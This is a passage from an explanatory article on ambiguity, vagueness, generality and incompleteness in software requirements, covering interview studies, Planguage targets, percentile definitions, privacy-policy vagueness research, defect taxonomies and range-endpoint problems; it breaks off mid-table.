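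2. Delete common words such as "the", "they" and "before", and reduce the others to their stems, so that "detector" and "detection" count as the same word.
3. Link each word to the one that follows it in a sentence. The length of the link is 1 divided by the number of times the two words occur together.
4. For each requirement, find the shortest route through each reader's network that connects the requirement's words.
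5. Compare the routes. If they have too little in common, treat the requirement as ambiguous.

Suppose the requirement is "The system shall block access after a violation" and one reader's documents contain "block access" once, which makes a direct link of length 1. They also contain "block account" five times and "account access" four times, so the route through "account" is only 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.45 long, and the method chooses it. In another reader's documents, which are about network security, the shortest route goes through "address". The first reader associates blocking with user accounts and the second with network addresses, so the customer needs to clarify what the system should block.

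*Detecting Pragmatic Ambiguity in Requirement Specification Using Novel Concept Maximum Matching Approach* (Aslam, Iqbal and colleagues, 2024) compares the older method with its own variant, which gives more weight to pairs of linked words. The comparison used 114 requirements, 43 of which people had marked as ambiguous. The last column combines the other two into one score (their harmonic mean), and the last row gives the results for a program that marks every requirement as ambiguous.

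| Method | Share of warnings that were correct | Share of ambiguous requirements found | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 51% | 63% | 0.56 |
| Aslam and colleagues | 65% | 90% | 0.75 |
| Mark everything | 38% | 100% | 0.55 |

The older method was hardly better than marking everything. The new variant was clearly better, and 39 of its 60 warnings were correct. But Aslam and colleagues set the threshold at the average similarity of all the requirements in the document. Unless every requirement scores the same, some will fall below the average, so the program would issue warnings even for an unambiguous document.

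The method also deletes pronouns, so it can't detect that "they" could mean the trucks or the roads. It is more likely to detect the ambiguity in the water tank example, provided that one reader's documents often mention waves together with water levels.

### Misunderstandings in customer interviews

Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi looked for ambiguity at an earlier stage, when customers first explain what they want. They simulated 34 interviews with 18 customers: 11 experts in fields such as medicine, agronomy and art history, and 7 software engineers. Each customer brought one or more product ideas. Ferrari played the analyst in every interview and noted whatever seemed ambiguous, and the team collected 232 such fragments from the notes and recordings.

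In their model, an analyst first interprets a remark and then checks whether the interpretation fits what the analyst already believes about the project. One customer wanted to control windscreen wipers by voice or by "tap control", which the analyst took to mean tapping by hand. Later the customer said, "I do not want to use the hands." The contradiction showed that the customer meant a tapping sound made with the voice.

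Ferrari and colleagues found that context accounted for most of the problems, and the usual lexical, syntactic and semantic signs for few. With the domain experts, the most common problem (30% of cases) was that the analyst could find no meaning in a remark, often because of an unfamiliar technical term. In another 21% of cases, the remark conflicted with the analyst's understanding of the field. With the software engineers, the analyst found no meaning in 24% of cases and several acceptable meanings in another 24%.

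This is moderate evidence that context matters most in interviews. Ferrari and colleagues give percentages for their own categories but not for the classical types, and warn against general conclusions. The same person conducted the interviews, noticed the ambiguities and helped to classify them. Ferrari and colleagues also count any failure to understand as ambiguity, even when the analyst has no interpretation. If ambiguity requires at least two readings, only about 40% of the cases with software engineers qualify, those in which the analyst saw several meanings or settled on the wrong one.

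The misunderstandings were often useful. In one interview, a customer wanted to know when the next bus would arrive and also where it was. The analyst couldn't see why the position mattered, and asked. The customer explained that they might choose another means of transport if traffic was delaying the bus. By the researchers' count, 91% of the ambiguities with software engineers and 96% of those with domain experts revealed something the customer had left unsaid. Ferrari and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity cues in requirements elicitation interviews*, turned the fragments into a list of warning signs for analysts.

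An analyst still misses many ambiguities during the conversation. In a small study by Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues, two reviewers listened to customer interviews. Only 26% of the ambiguities were noticed by both the analysts and the reviewers, and the reviewers alone noticed another 46%. Spoletini, Ferrari and colleagues tested such reviews with 42 students in the United States and Australia. The students found 32% of the ambiguities during the interviews and 68% afterwards, when the analyst and another reviewer reviewed the interviews. These counts may include remarks that the analyst had understood correctly. But the analysts and the other reviewers found significantly different ambiguities, so it is worth having a second person listen to the recording even if the analyst has reviewed it.

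## Vagueness: terms without a sharp boundary

A term is vague if it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply and no further inquiry can settle the question. An analyst can often resolve an ambiguous word by asking the writer which meaning they had in mind, but asking what "fast" means in "The search page shall respond fast" may produce no answer, because the writer may never have thought of a number. Some benchmarks for language models also call a task "vague" when its statement leaves out details, which is a different problem.

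The condition about inquiry excludes cases where people only lack information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative borderline cases, which a better method could settle, from absolute ones, which no method could. A tester with a stopwatch may not be able to tell whether a page took more than a second, but the server's log can settle that. If the log shows exactly 1.4 seconds and the tester still can't say whether that is fast, more precise timing won't help.

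It is also unclear where the borderline cases begin. If a response time of 0.1 seconds is clearly fast and 1.4 seconds is borderline, there is no obvious point in between where responses stop being clearly fast. This suggests that "borderline" is itself vague, though several philosophers deny it. Changing "fast" to "clearly fast" in a requirement therefore changes which cases are doubtful but doesn't remove the doubt.

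### A paradox about response time

Vague words give rise to an old puzzle called the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. Applied to the search page, it runs as follows:

1. A response after 100 milliseconds is fast.
2. If a response after *n* milliseconds is fast, so is a response after *n* + 1 milliseconds.
3. Therefore, a response after 10,000 milliseconds is fast.

The conclusion follows from applying the second statement 9,900 times, but it is plainly false for a search page. The first statement is true, so the second must be false. But then some number of milliseconds must be fast while one more is not, although no user could notice the difference.

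Égré (2026) reports in *Vagueness* that some philosophers think such a boundary exists but nobody can know where it is, while others think the meaning of the word is open. Égré favours combining the two explanations. A programmer doesn't have to choose between them, because neither offers a way to find the number by studying the word "fast". But the dashboard of active users and an automatic test of the search page both need an exact limit, so somebody has to pick one.

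That choice is different from clearing up an ambiguity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker can state which sense of "child" they meant, offspring or young person, but can't make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Similarly, a customer who answers "one second" when asked what "fast" means is usually making a new decision, and the document should record it as one. Égré uses "ambiguity" more broadly, counting vagueness as a form of it.

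### A measured quantity and a threshold

Linguists have a simple way to describe what "fast" leaves open. In an account set out by Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, the basic meaning of "tall" is a relation between a person and a degree of height, which holds if the person is at least that tall. "Fast", said of a response, would then relate the response to a length of time:

fast(*x*, *d*): the response time of *x* is at most *d*.

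Phrases such as "within two seconds" fix *d*. The plain word "fast" doesn't, so the context *C* has to supply a threshold *θ*:

*x* is fast in *C* if time(*x*) ≤ *θ*(*C*).

*x* is faster than *y* if time(*x*) < time(*y*).

The definition of "faster" doesn't contain *θ*, which explains why "faster" is precise when "fast" is vague. A developer can tell that 300 milliseconds is faster than 305 without knowing whether either is fast. People use "fast compared to" only when the gap is large enough to matter, so "The new version shall be fast compared to the old one" is still vague. "The new version shall be faster than the old one" is precise, but an improvement of one millisecond would satisfy it.

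Three seconds is fast for generating an annual sales report but very slow for displaying a typed letter. Stating what kind of response a requirement covers, as in "fast for a search of ten million records", narrows the range of possible thresholds but still leaves borderline cases.

Some words that allow degrees don't need a threshold from context. Kennedy notes that the plain form of certain adjectives doesn't lead to the sorites paradox. "Empty" is one of these words. One bottle can be emptier than another, but a queue with one job left is not empty, so a requirement that a queue be empty before the system shuts down doesn't need to specify a number.

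Kennedy acknowledges a gap in the account. If "tall" always needs a degree, one would expect some language to have a word that supplies it in sentences like "Kim is tall", but linguists know of none. A rival approach treats the vague plain form ("tall") as basic and builds the comparative ("taller") from it. The dispute matters little for requirements, because both approaches attribute vagueness to something the context doesn't completely settle.

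### Why qualities attract vague words

Whether software meets a functional requirement is usually a yes-or-no question. For example, a receipt either shows the order number or doesn't. But speed, usability, security and reliability come in degrees, and people naturally ask for more of them with adjectives that set no threshold.

Many of these qualities also have several dimensions. Égré observes that a word such as "good" leaves open which features matter and how to weigh them. "Easy to use" can mean quick to learn or quick to operate after practice. A booking system that staff control with typed codes may be quick for an experienced agent but baffling for a new one. People also set thresholds by their own standards. Égré cites research in which the age people considered "old" depended on their own age.

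Vague words are also convenient. A customer and a supplier can agree to "fast" before either knows what a one-second response would cost, and a vague statement is less likely than a precise one to turn out false.

In the Handbook, Berry and colleagues call a requirement vague if it isn't clear how to measure whether the software fulfils it, and add that requirements such as "fast response time" often have this fault. Their criterion also covers some requirements with a sharp boundary. A single lost message violates "The system shall never lose a message", but no test can show that the system will never lose one.

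Their list of vague words is broader still, including "easy", "efficient" and "user-friendly" but also the verbs "support" and "handle". "The system shall support PDF files" could require the system to store, display or edit the files. These are separate options rather than points on a scale, so adding a number wouldn't help.

### Scales, procedures and targets

Tom Gilb, a consultant on systems engineering, devised a notation called Planguage that breaks a quality down into separate entries. For the search page, they might look like this:

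| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Gist | Search results appear fast |
| Scale | The time within which 95% of searches show their full results |
| Meter | A one-hour automatic test from an office computer, at 200 searches a minute |
| Fail | 2 seconds |
| Goal | 1 second |
| Stretch | 0.5 seconds |

The scale defines the quantity, the meter describes how to measure it, and the last three entries set levels. A result of 1.4 seconds was a borderline case of "fast", but it is now clearly acceptable and clearly short of the goal. The range between acceptable and good has sharp limits at one and two seconds, though somebody still has to choose them.

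The same entries work for usability if the writer picks one dimension at a time. For "easy to learn", the scale could be the share of new clerks who complete a refund without help on their first attempt, and the meter could be a trial with 20 newly hired clerks. Speed for experienced clerks would need its own scale.

### One set of measurements, three answers

The scale needs particular care for speed, because a page's response time varies. Suppose a tester records ten responses, nine of 100 milliseconds and one of 3,000. The mean is (9 × 100 + 3,000) / 10 = 390 milliseconds. The median, the middle of the ordered list, is 100. The 95th percentile is the shortest time that at least 95% of the responses don't exceed. It is 3,000 here, because the nine quick responses make up only 90%.

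The table compares this page with a steady one that always takes 390 milliseconds.

| Requirement | Uneven page | Steady page |
|---|---|---|
| Mean at most 400 ms | 390, passes | 390, passes |
| Median at most 200 ms | 100, passes | 390, fails |
| 95th percentile at most 1,000 ms | 3,000, fails | 390, passes |

The uneven page has the lower median response time, the steady page has the lower 95th percentile, and their means are equal. "Faster" is precise for a single response but unclear for a page with many responses. Even a requirement that sets a limit in milliseconds has several readings if it doesn't name the statistic.

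For a small sample, a requirement may need to state how to calculate the percentile as well as which percentile to use. Some statistical software interpolates along a straight line between neighbouring measurements. For these ten responses, a common version of that method gives 100 + 0.55 × 2,900 = 1,695 milliseconds. With a limit of 2,000 milliseconds, the uneven page would pass by this method and fail by the other.

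The requirement also has to state the load and where response time is measured. A search that takes 100 milliseconds for one user may take seconds when a thousand people search at once. The server may finish in 200 milliseconds while a user on a slow mobile connection waits two seconds.

### Requirements that bend

A fixed limit turns a gradual quality into pass or fail. *RELAX* proposes a requirements language of the same name that allows degrees between the two, for systems that have to cope with changing conditions. The language includes phrases such as "as early as possible", "as close as possible to" and "as many as possible", and defines each in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1.

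The paper's example is an office that synchronizes the business contacts on Alice's two phones and desktop computer. In the strict version, synchronization starts when she enters the room, repeats every 30 minutes, and keeps the data on all devices identical at all times. If one phone loses its connection, a program might keep the data identical by returning every device to the old data, so Alice could miss a new contact. In the relaxed version, as many devices as possible have the same data, and all of them do eventually. The two connected devices get the new contact immediately and the third gets it later.

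An engineer could instead write out an alternative for each kind of failure, but would have to foresee every kind. In RELAX, the engineer asks whether a requirement must always hold. If so, it stays strict. Otherwise, the engineer relaxes it and lists the conditions the system must monitor, such as Alice's location and the state of the network.

If a 30-minute interval fully satisfies "as close as possible to 30 minutes" and satisfaction falls linearly to zero at 40 minutes, then a 33-minute interval satisfies the requirement to degree 0.7. This degree measures how close the interval is to what the customer wanted. It is not a probability, because the interval is known to be 33 minutes.

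Degrees of satisfaction let a running system compare options, for example when deciding whether to delay one update to save another. They are less useful for deciding whether the customer should accept the product. That decision still needs a lowest acceptable degree, and someone has to choose how quickly satisfaction falls, just as they would have to choose a limit in seconds.

### Arbitrary numbers

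Berry and colleagues themselves raise an objection to replacing "fast" with a number, describing the result as "arbitrary quantification" that leaves readers wondering whether it captures the essence of the requirement. The objection is both that another number could have been chosen just as well and that software can meet the number without meeting the need.

The complaint about arbitrariness is the weaker one. Nothing makes 1,000 milliseconds better than 1,001, but the same is true of any speed limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people judge a precise version of a vague term by its simplicity, its usefulness and how well it preserves ordinary usage. By that standard, one second is a good limit for a search page if times well under it are clearly fast and times well over it are not. If the document gives no number, the programmer who sets a time-out or the tester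 who writes a test will choose one anyway, perhaps without telling the customer.

A team can also base the number on evidence. In 1907, Émile Borel proposed describing a vague word by how its use varies between speakers. Suppose a survey shows that users' thresholds for a fast search follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 250. Then 84% of them would call a response fast at 750 milliseconds, 50% at 1,000, and 16% at 1,250. For 95% of users to call the search fast, the limit must be 1,000 − 1.645 × 250 ≈ 590 milliseconds. Someone still has to choose the 95%, but a customer can discuss a percentage of users more easily than a number of milliseconds.

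The more serious complaint is that a measurable limit can miss the user's need. If a page has to send 20 separate requests and each has a 5% chance of being slow, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of page views include at least one slow request. The requests can therefore meet a limit on the 95th percentile even though most page views include a slow one. A supplier can also meet a time limit by returning fewer results.

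A better scale would solve both problems, for instance by timing the whole page and requiring full results. But the team will notice a wrong scale only if it remembers what the scale was for. The Handbook recommends adding a "fit criterion", a condition the product must meet to satisfy a requirement, to leave less room for interpretation. "Fast" then stays in the document as the need, and the number is its test. The vague word still informs the programmer, much as learning that a stranger is tall makes greater heights more likely without ruling any out.

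Some qualities have no measure that captures them well. "The memorial page shall be dignified" is a reasonable requirement, but a word count or a list of permitted colours would be a poor substitute for it. The project would do better to name the person who will decide whether the page is dignified, though the supplier then has to accept the risk that this person will reject it.

### Why lawyers keep "reasonable"

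Lawmakers often choose vague terms on purpose. Massey and colleagues explain that lawyers might require "reasonable" encryption because a particular algorithm or standard could be out of date in a few years. If a 1990 law had required DES, then the US government's standard cipher, companies would still have had to use it after a purpose-built machine broke it in under three days in 1998. A duty to use reasonable encryption would have obliged them to switch to a stronger cipher.

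The vague term works in law because a judge can decide later whether a company's encryption was reasonable, after hearing what was available and what it cost. Software engineers have to choose an algorithm before anyone has judged it, and they can't remove the word from the law. A sensible software requirement names a specific algorithm, cites the legal duty it serves, and sets a date for reviewing the choice.

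Vagueness can also benefit the writer while leaving the reader less informed. *Strategic Indeterminacy and Online Privacy Policies* examined 350 privacy policies under the European Union's data protection law, which requires companies to state explicitly why they process personal data. A considerable number were strategically vague about these purposes. Companies aren't always trying to mislead, since their lawyers have to describe many uses of data accurately and can't foresee them all. A statement like "We may share some information with certain partners" protects the company because it is hard to prove false, but it gives an engineer almost nothing to implement.

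### How readers judge vague terms

Privacy policies have given researchers material for measuring how people react to such wording. Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues (2016), in *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception*, collected vague terms from 15 policies and ranked them through paired comparisons. They analysed the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each term *i* a positive weight *w*ᵢ and sets the probability that it ranks above term *j* at

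*w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ).

So a term with twice the weight of another would rank above it two times out of three. The method suits vagueness because people can compare two phrases without agreeing on how vague a phrase must be to count as vague. In further surveys, participants were less willing to share personal information when the description was vaguer, so vague wording also hurts the company.

People agree less when they rate sentences on a scale. Lebanoff and Liu (2018), in *Automatic Detection of Vague Words and Sentences in Privacy Policies*, selected about 4,500 sentences from 100 website policies. Each sentence contained at least one of 40 cue words compiled by experts. Five crowd workers marked the vague terms in each sentence and rated the sentence from 1 (extremely clear) to 5 (extremely vague). The average rating was 2.4. At least three of the five workers gave the same rating for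 47.2% of the sentences, and at least four did for 12.5%.

This agreement is modest, though Lebanoff and Liu consider it reasonable. Five people picking whole numbers from 1 to 5 at random would produce at least three matching ratings about 29% of the time, and more often if they all favoured low numbers, as these workers seem to have done. The workers also disagreed about which words made the sentences vague. Even after the researchers discarded every word that only one worker had marked, only 46.1% of the remaining words had been marked by three or more workers.

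The workers marked 1,124 different terms, far more than the 40 cue words. "May" was the most frequent, with 1,575 marks, followed by "personal information" with 465. But whether "may" is vague depends on the sentence. "Users may post to our website" gives permission, while "We may use the information" leaves open whether the company will. A word search for "may" in a requirements document would therefore flag many clear permissions. The study measured how vague sentences seemed, so it doesn't show how much readers would disagree about what the company is allowed to do.

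Bradley (2023), in *Privacy Policy Indeterminacy*, studied the court filings of independent experts appointed to decide whether companies could lawfully transfer consumers' private data, for example when selling it in a liquidation. The experts disagreed about the meaning of common, standard provisions in ordinary situations. So an engineer who has to program which transfers a policy allows can't assume that a second expert would approve the same rules as the first.

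## Generality, underspecification and incompleteness

A requirement can leave choices open even when its words are neither vague nor ambiguous. "The system shall send the member a message" permits an e-mail or a text message because "message" is a general word that covers both, just as "cousin" covers both male and female relatives.

Berry and colleagues follow the linguist Cruse in contrasting "Sue is visiting her cousin" with "We finally reached the bank". "Cousin" is general, so speaker and listener can leave the cousin's sex, height and age open. "Bank" is ambiguous. Speaker and listener have to choose a meaning, because no broad meaning covers both riversides and financial institutions, and their choices have to match. "Cousin" is also not vague, since it is clear who counts as a cousin, and a speaker who wants to be more precise can say "male cousin".

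### The identity test

Almost any sentence fits several situations, so finding two that fit doesn't prove that the sentence has two meanings. Zwicky and Sadock's *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* gives the example "She wore a sweater". The sweater may be white or coloured, but "sweater" doesn't have a separate meaning for each. Adding "white" doesn't show whether the original sentence is ambiguous, because an extra word can either supply a missing detail or select a meaning.

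They recommend tests that use expressions such as "and so did", which repeat the meaning of earlier words. "Morton tossed down his lunch" can mean that he ate it quickly or threw it on the ground. If the phrase were general, "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches" could describe one man eating and the other throwing. It can't, except as a joke, so the phrase is ambiguous. By contrast, "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State and a prominent composer" is general about time, because she may have held the post for years and become a prominent composer last week.

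The test correctly classifies the two standard examples, "cousin" as general and "bank" as ambiguous. "Sue is visiting her cousin, and so is Tom" is acceptable if her cousin is a man and his is a woman. "Sue reached the bank, and so did Tom" can't mean that she got to the river and he got to the cash machine. The test also works on the alarm requirement discussed under lexical ambiguity. In "The left button shall turn off the alarm, and so shall the right one", the left button can't only stop the noise while the right one disables the alarm permanently, so "turn off" has two meanings.

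The test depends on whether a sentence sounds natural, but a sentence can sound odd for reasons other than ambiguity. Zwicky and Sadock note that "Stan croaked, and then Ollie croaked" is strange if Stan imitated a frog and Ollie died, although the sentence repeats the verb in full. The strangeness fades if the listener knows that Stan imitates animals and that Ollie has a weak heart and a terror of frogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives an example with a vague word. If James wants to meet a man who is tall for a philosopher and Jane wants to meet one who is tall for a jockey, "James and Jane want to meet a tall man" sounds slightly wrong, though few people would call "tall" ambiguous.

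The test fails when one meaning includes the other. "Dog" can mean any canine or only a male one. Suppose the speaker of "I saw a dog, and so did Harold" saw a male and Harold saw a female. The sentence is true with the broad meaning in both halves, so its truth doesn't show whether the two halves can use different meanings.

This affects Massey and colleagues' example of semantic ambiguity, "Fred and Ethel are married". Two people who are married to each other are both married, so one understanding is a special case of the other. Three linguists told Zwicky and Sadock that the identity test showed a sentence of the same form to be ambiguous. Zwicky and Sadock disagreed, because anyone who is married is married to someone.

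Testing whether the word can be denied works better in such cases. "That dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch" makes sense because the first "dog" can have the broad meaning and the second the narrow one. "That lion isn't a lion; it's a lioness" is a contradiction, so "lion" has only one meaning.

### A hard case: "remove duplicates"

Suppose a program receives the list 3, 1, 3, 2 and the requirement is "Remove duplicates". If "duplicate" means an extra copy, the result is 3, 1, 2. If it means any item that has a copy, both 3s are removed and the result is 1, 2.

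Every extra copy is also an item that has a copy, so the second meaning includes the first, and the identity test has the same problem as with "dog". A program that returns 1, 2 has removed the extra copy. "The program removed the duplicates from list A, and did the same to list B" is therefore true in the "extra copy" sense even if the program removed both threes from A and only one from B.

Requiring the program to remove the duplicates and nothing else solves this, because returning 1, 2 is then wrong in the first sense and returning 3, 1, 2 is wrong in the second. "Remove the duplicates and nothing else from list A, and do the same to list B" can't naturally mean that A keeps one three and B keeps none, which suggests that "duplicate" is ambiguous. The fact that "One of these duplicates isn't a duplicate, it's the original" makes sense also suggests this.

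"Remove duplicates" is, however, general about which copy stays and what makes two items the same. A program that keeps one three from the list 3, 1, 3, 2 can keep the first, which gives 3, 1, 2, or the last, which gives 1, 3, 2. It could keep the first in list A and the last in list B and still comply. "Remove duplicates from the customer table and the photo folder" can sensibly mean comparing e-mail addresses in the table and images in the folder.

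These labels describe the language and don't predict which choice will cause harm. If two customer records share an e-mail address but have different telephone numbers, keeping the wrong record could lose the only working number, even though the phrase is merely general on this point.

### Readings as sets of acceptable results

None of these authors puts all the notions into one model, but their definitions fit together if a reading of a requirement fixes, for each input *x*, a set *S*(*x*) of acceptable results. A program satisfies the reading if its result for every input belongs to the set. The notions then differ as follows:

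- Ambiguity: the text has several readings, and their sets differ for at least one input.
- Generality: the text has one reading, and its set contains several results for at least one input.
- Vagueness: for some results, no inquiry can settle whether they belong to the set.
- Incompleteness: for some inputs, the text doesn't provide a set.

All four occur in the requirement "The shop shall refund large orders to the customer's account within 30 days of cancellation."

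| Notion | What the requirement leaves open | Question for the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Account" could be a bank account or an account with the shop, which holds credit for later purchases | Which account did you mean? |
| Generality | The money can arrive on any day up to the 30th | Does any of these days suit you? |
| Vagueness | An order for €5,000 is large and one for €5 is not, but €200 is a borderline case | Where should the limit be? |
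| Incompleteness | The customer may have closed the account | What should happen then? |

If a customer cancels an order for €5,000 and the day of cancellation counts as day 0, each reading of "account" allows 31 results, one for each day, and the two readings have no result in common. It is unsettled whether the shop may keep the money for the €200 order. If the account is closed, the program can't produce any of the listed results, and the requirement doesn't specify another.

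A programmer who has nobody to ask can look for a result that fits every reading of a requirement. Deleting the user and sending the notification on the same day fits both readings of "within a month", and one shared hallway fits any reading of "All sections have a hallway". This also avoids having to settle how many readings such a sentence has, which linguists dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubt about whether "Every man loves a woman" has two readings or only a general one that covers the case of a single woman. No result fits both kinds of account unless the shop pays twice.

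Ambiguity also differs from inconsistency in this model. If a requirement is ambiguous, the programmer doesn't know which of several sets the program has to satisfy. Two requirements are inconsistent if no program can satisfy both, because their sets have no result in common for some input. For example, if a glossary defines "account" as a bank account and another requirement forbids payments to bank accounts, no program can comply even though every word is clear.

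### When an open choice matters

A general requirement and an underspecified one can have the same wording. Suppose a manager writes "Return the names of the customers who ordered today", and four customers did. A program can list their names in 24 ways. A manager who wants to send each customer a voucher will accept any of them, so the requirement is general. A manager who has to look the customers up in a long printed list will accept only alphabetical order, so the requirement is underspecified because it doesn't mention the order.

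Let *A*(*x*) be the set of results the writer will accept for input *x*. The requirement is harmlessly general if every result in *S*(*x*) is also in *A*(*x*), and underspecified if at least one is not. The wording determines *S* but not *A*, so an inspector who has only the sentence can't tell which case applies.

Hidden tests can determine which outputs are acceptable, in place of the writer. A test that compares the program's list with "Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev" name by name rejects 23 of the 24 possible orders. If the test sorts both lists first, it accepts all 24. The same task statement could therefore be general in one benchmark and underspecified in another.

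The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "I ordered filet mignon", which doesn't specify whether the meat should be cooked. A customer will object to raw meat in a restaurant but not at a butcher's. The encyclopedia uses "underspecification" broadly, for any detail a sentence leaves open, whether or not anyone minds.

The restaurant's customer doesn't need to say "cooked", because everyone knows what restaurants do, and many omissions in requirements are safe for the same reason. But a programmer from another field may not share the knowledge that makes an omission safe, and a writer may not know which results are acceptable until they see one on the screen. In that case, *A* is still unsettled when the programmer has to choose.

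Harwell, Aslaksen and colleagues, quoted by Berry and colleagues, draw a similar line between two aspects of an unambiguous requirement. Inspectors can check for badly constructed sentences without consulting the author or the users. They can measure a lack of detail only with a group of users, because it depends on the assumptions those users make automatically. Users can reveal the gap this way, but they can't always show that it matters. Ten programmers might return the customers in ten different orders, and the manager with the vouchers might be satisfied with all ten. ClarifyGPT treats differing outputs as a sign of ambiguity, so it could raise a false alarm in such a case.

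### Is missing information a kind of ambiguity?

Gause and Weinberg count missing information as a source of ambiguity. They say it goes missing because people observe and remember imperfectly, leave out what seems self-evident and generalize wrongly. Their example is a means of protection, which could be an igloo, a castle or a space station.

The identity test classifies that example as general, because "Build a means of protection for the Arctic expedition, and do the same for the astronauts" could be satisfied by an igloo and a space station. Someone who builds an igloo and someone who builds a castle understand the words the same way but fill in the missing details differently. If the customer would be content with either building, nothing is wrong with the requirement.

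Berry and colleagues, whose Handbook concentrates on faulty expression, use the distinction between faulty expression and missing information to explain why experts disagree about whether ambiguity is tolerable. In their account, experts who reject ambiguity altogether, such as Davis and Parnas, mean faulty expression, while those who accept it for a while, such as Goguen and Mullery, mean missing information. Goguen argues that leaving points open lets requirements develop gradually, before anyone has weighed cost against everything else. Mullery adds that a specification with every detail fixed takes much more work to change.

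This is a good reason to distinguish the two. Postponing a decision can be sensible, whereas a pronoun that could refer to two things rarely helps anybody. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because Goguen also mentions deliberate ambiguities that settle conflicts diplomatically, which he considers common in large government-funded projects.

Massey and colleagues, by contrast, count incompleteness as a type of ambiguity. For example, the health records regulation their volunteers examined requires software to let "certain users" adjust notifications about drug interactions, but an engineer has to know which users and what they may adjust.

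They know that linguists regard a general statement as having a single broad meaning, but they care about whether software can comply. Their position is reasonable for engineers working from a regulation, who can't rewrite it and have to settle each open point, whatever it is called.

But the scheme then puts the same problem under two headings. Massey and colleagues give the rule that software must "compare two or more medication lists" as an example of semantic ambiguity, because a program could compare the lists by length, cost or drug interactions. The rule leaves out the same kind of detail as "certain users" does. One system could compare some lists by cost and others by interactions and comply with the rule in both cases, so by the identity test "compare" is general rather than ambiguous.

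Keeping incompleteness separate also helps inspectors find it. An inspector can discover that "account" has two meanings by studying the sentence, but no word in it shows that the closed account is missing. To notice that, the inspector has to go through the situations the software could meet and look for one that the document doesn't cover.

### Defect taxonomies

Taxonomies of requirements defects usually separate omission, ambiguity and inconsistency. *Building a Requirement Fault Taxonomy*, based on faults from six NASA systems including the International Space Station, has a major category for each, and others for incorrect and redundant requirements. Omission covers whole requirements that are missing, as well as missing external constants and descriptions of the system's initial state. Ambiguity covers improper translation and lack of clarity. Inconsistency covers conflicts within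 the specification and with something outside it.

Langenfeld, Post and Podelski, in *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, classified the requirements defects from a Bosch project to develop a voltage converter for hybrid cars. They based their classes on the qualities required by IEEE standard 830, so a defect can make a requirement ambiguous, incomplete, inconsistent, incorrect or unverifiable, among other things. They separately recorded which part of the requirement was at fault, such as its wording, its timing or a calculation, so a wording defect is not necessarily an ambiguity.

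Walia and Carver (2009), in *A systematic literature review to identify and classify software requirement errors*, classify errors, which are mistakes in somebody's thinking, rather than faults, which are the resulting flaws in the document. From 149 papers in software engineering and psychology, they derived 14 classes of error and grouped them into people, process and documentation errors.

This scheme has no separate class for omission, because many errors can cause that fault. In one example, a communication error, a customer doesn't mention that up to four analysts will use a loan system at once, so the requirements provide for only one. In another, an analysis error, the analysis fails to consider two simultaneous transactions involving the same loan, so the document doesn't define what happens. None of the example faults is an ambiguity or an inconsistency.

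| Problem | *Building a Requirement Fault Taxonomy* | Langenfeld and colleagues | Massey and colleagues | Walia and Carver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed information is absent | omitted or missing | incomplete | incompleteness, a type of ambiguity | a fault with many possible causes |
| Several readings | ambiguous | ambiguous | five other types of ambiguity | not among the example faults |
| Requirements conflict | inconsistent | inconsistent | no type | not among the example faults |

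Some defects are hard to classify even with separate classes. Langenfeld and colleagues call "average" ambiguous because the requirement doesn't specify the exact set of samples. If the last four voltages are 10, 10, 10 and 16, the average is 13 over the last two samples and 11.5 over all four. "Average" means the same thing in both calculations, so by the identity test the word is general, and "incomplete" would describe the defect better. "Ambiguous" would fit if it were unclear whether "average" meant the mean or the median.

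One of their incomplete requirements involves a state machine, which describes the states a system can be in and the moves between them. The conditions for some of the moves were left out by mistake, so in certain situations the system could either enter an error state or do something else, although it should have entered the error state whenever it could. A designer with no preference between the two moves could have drawn the same state machine on purpose. A reviewer therefore had to know that errors take priority to recognize the defect.

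## Boundaries, numbers, units and formats

A requirement can leave open choices so small that neither the writer nor the reader notices them. A limit may or may not include its endpoint, a half can round up or down, and a list can start at 0 or 1. The linguistic types of ambiguity cover these cases poorly, and the wording looks exact because it often contains a number.

### Whether a limit includes its endpoint

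In Davis's rule about display formats, "up to 12" is lexically ambiguous because it may or may not include 12. Berry and colleagues would replace it with "up to and including 12". They also warn that "minimum" and "maximum" leave the endpoint open. This is less convincing, since customers expect a shop with a minimum order of €10 to accept an order of exactly €10.

"Between" can include or exclude the endpoints of a range. "A whole number between 1 and 10" allows ten numbers if both endpoints count, nine if only one does and eight if neither does. Programming languages also handle ranges differently. SQL's `BETWEEN` operator includes both endpoints, while Python's `range(1, 10)` stops at 9.

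Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, used a language model to translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic five times. A solver (a program that checks logical formulas) then searched for situations in which two translations disagreed, and found them for 12 requirements (19%). Three of the 12 concern endpoints, including one that the fluid's temperature must be "within 33 to 40°C". If a sensor reports whole degrees, every temperature from about 39.5 to 40.5 appears as 40, so the reading could often be exactly at that endpoint.

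The other two set the limit for detecting air at 0.2 mL for a flow of "0 to 200 mL/min" and at 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min". The limit at exactly 200 mL/min depends on how the programmer reads each range.

| First range includes 200 | Second range includes 200 | Limit at 200 mL/min |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.2 mL |
| no | yes | 0.3 mL |
| yes | yes | the requirements contradict each other |
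| no | no | none |

So one lexical ambiguity can turn into an inconsistency or a gap, and an inspector might record it under any of the three headings.

The model then rewrote the requirements until its translations agreed, and assigned 200 to the lower limit. Agreement shows that the model interprets the new wording consistently, but not that the manufacturer meant 0.2 mL. Hall and Eiers therefore leave the final check to a person.

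### Which type each choice belongs to

The table gives other small choices of this kind.

| Requirement | What a program might do | Type |
|---|---|---|
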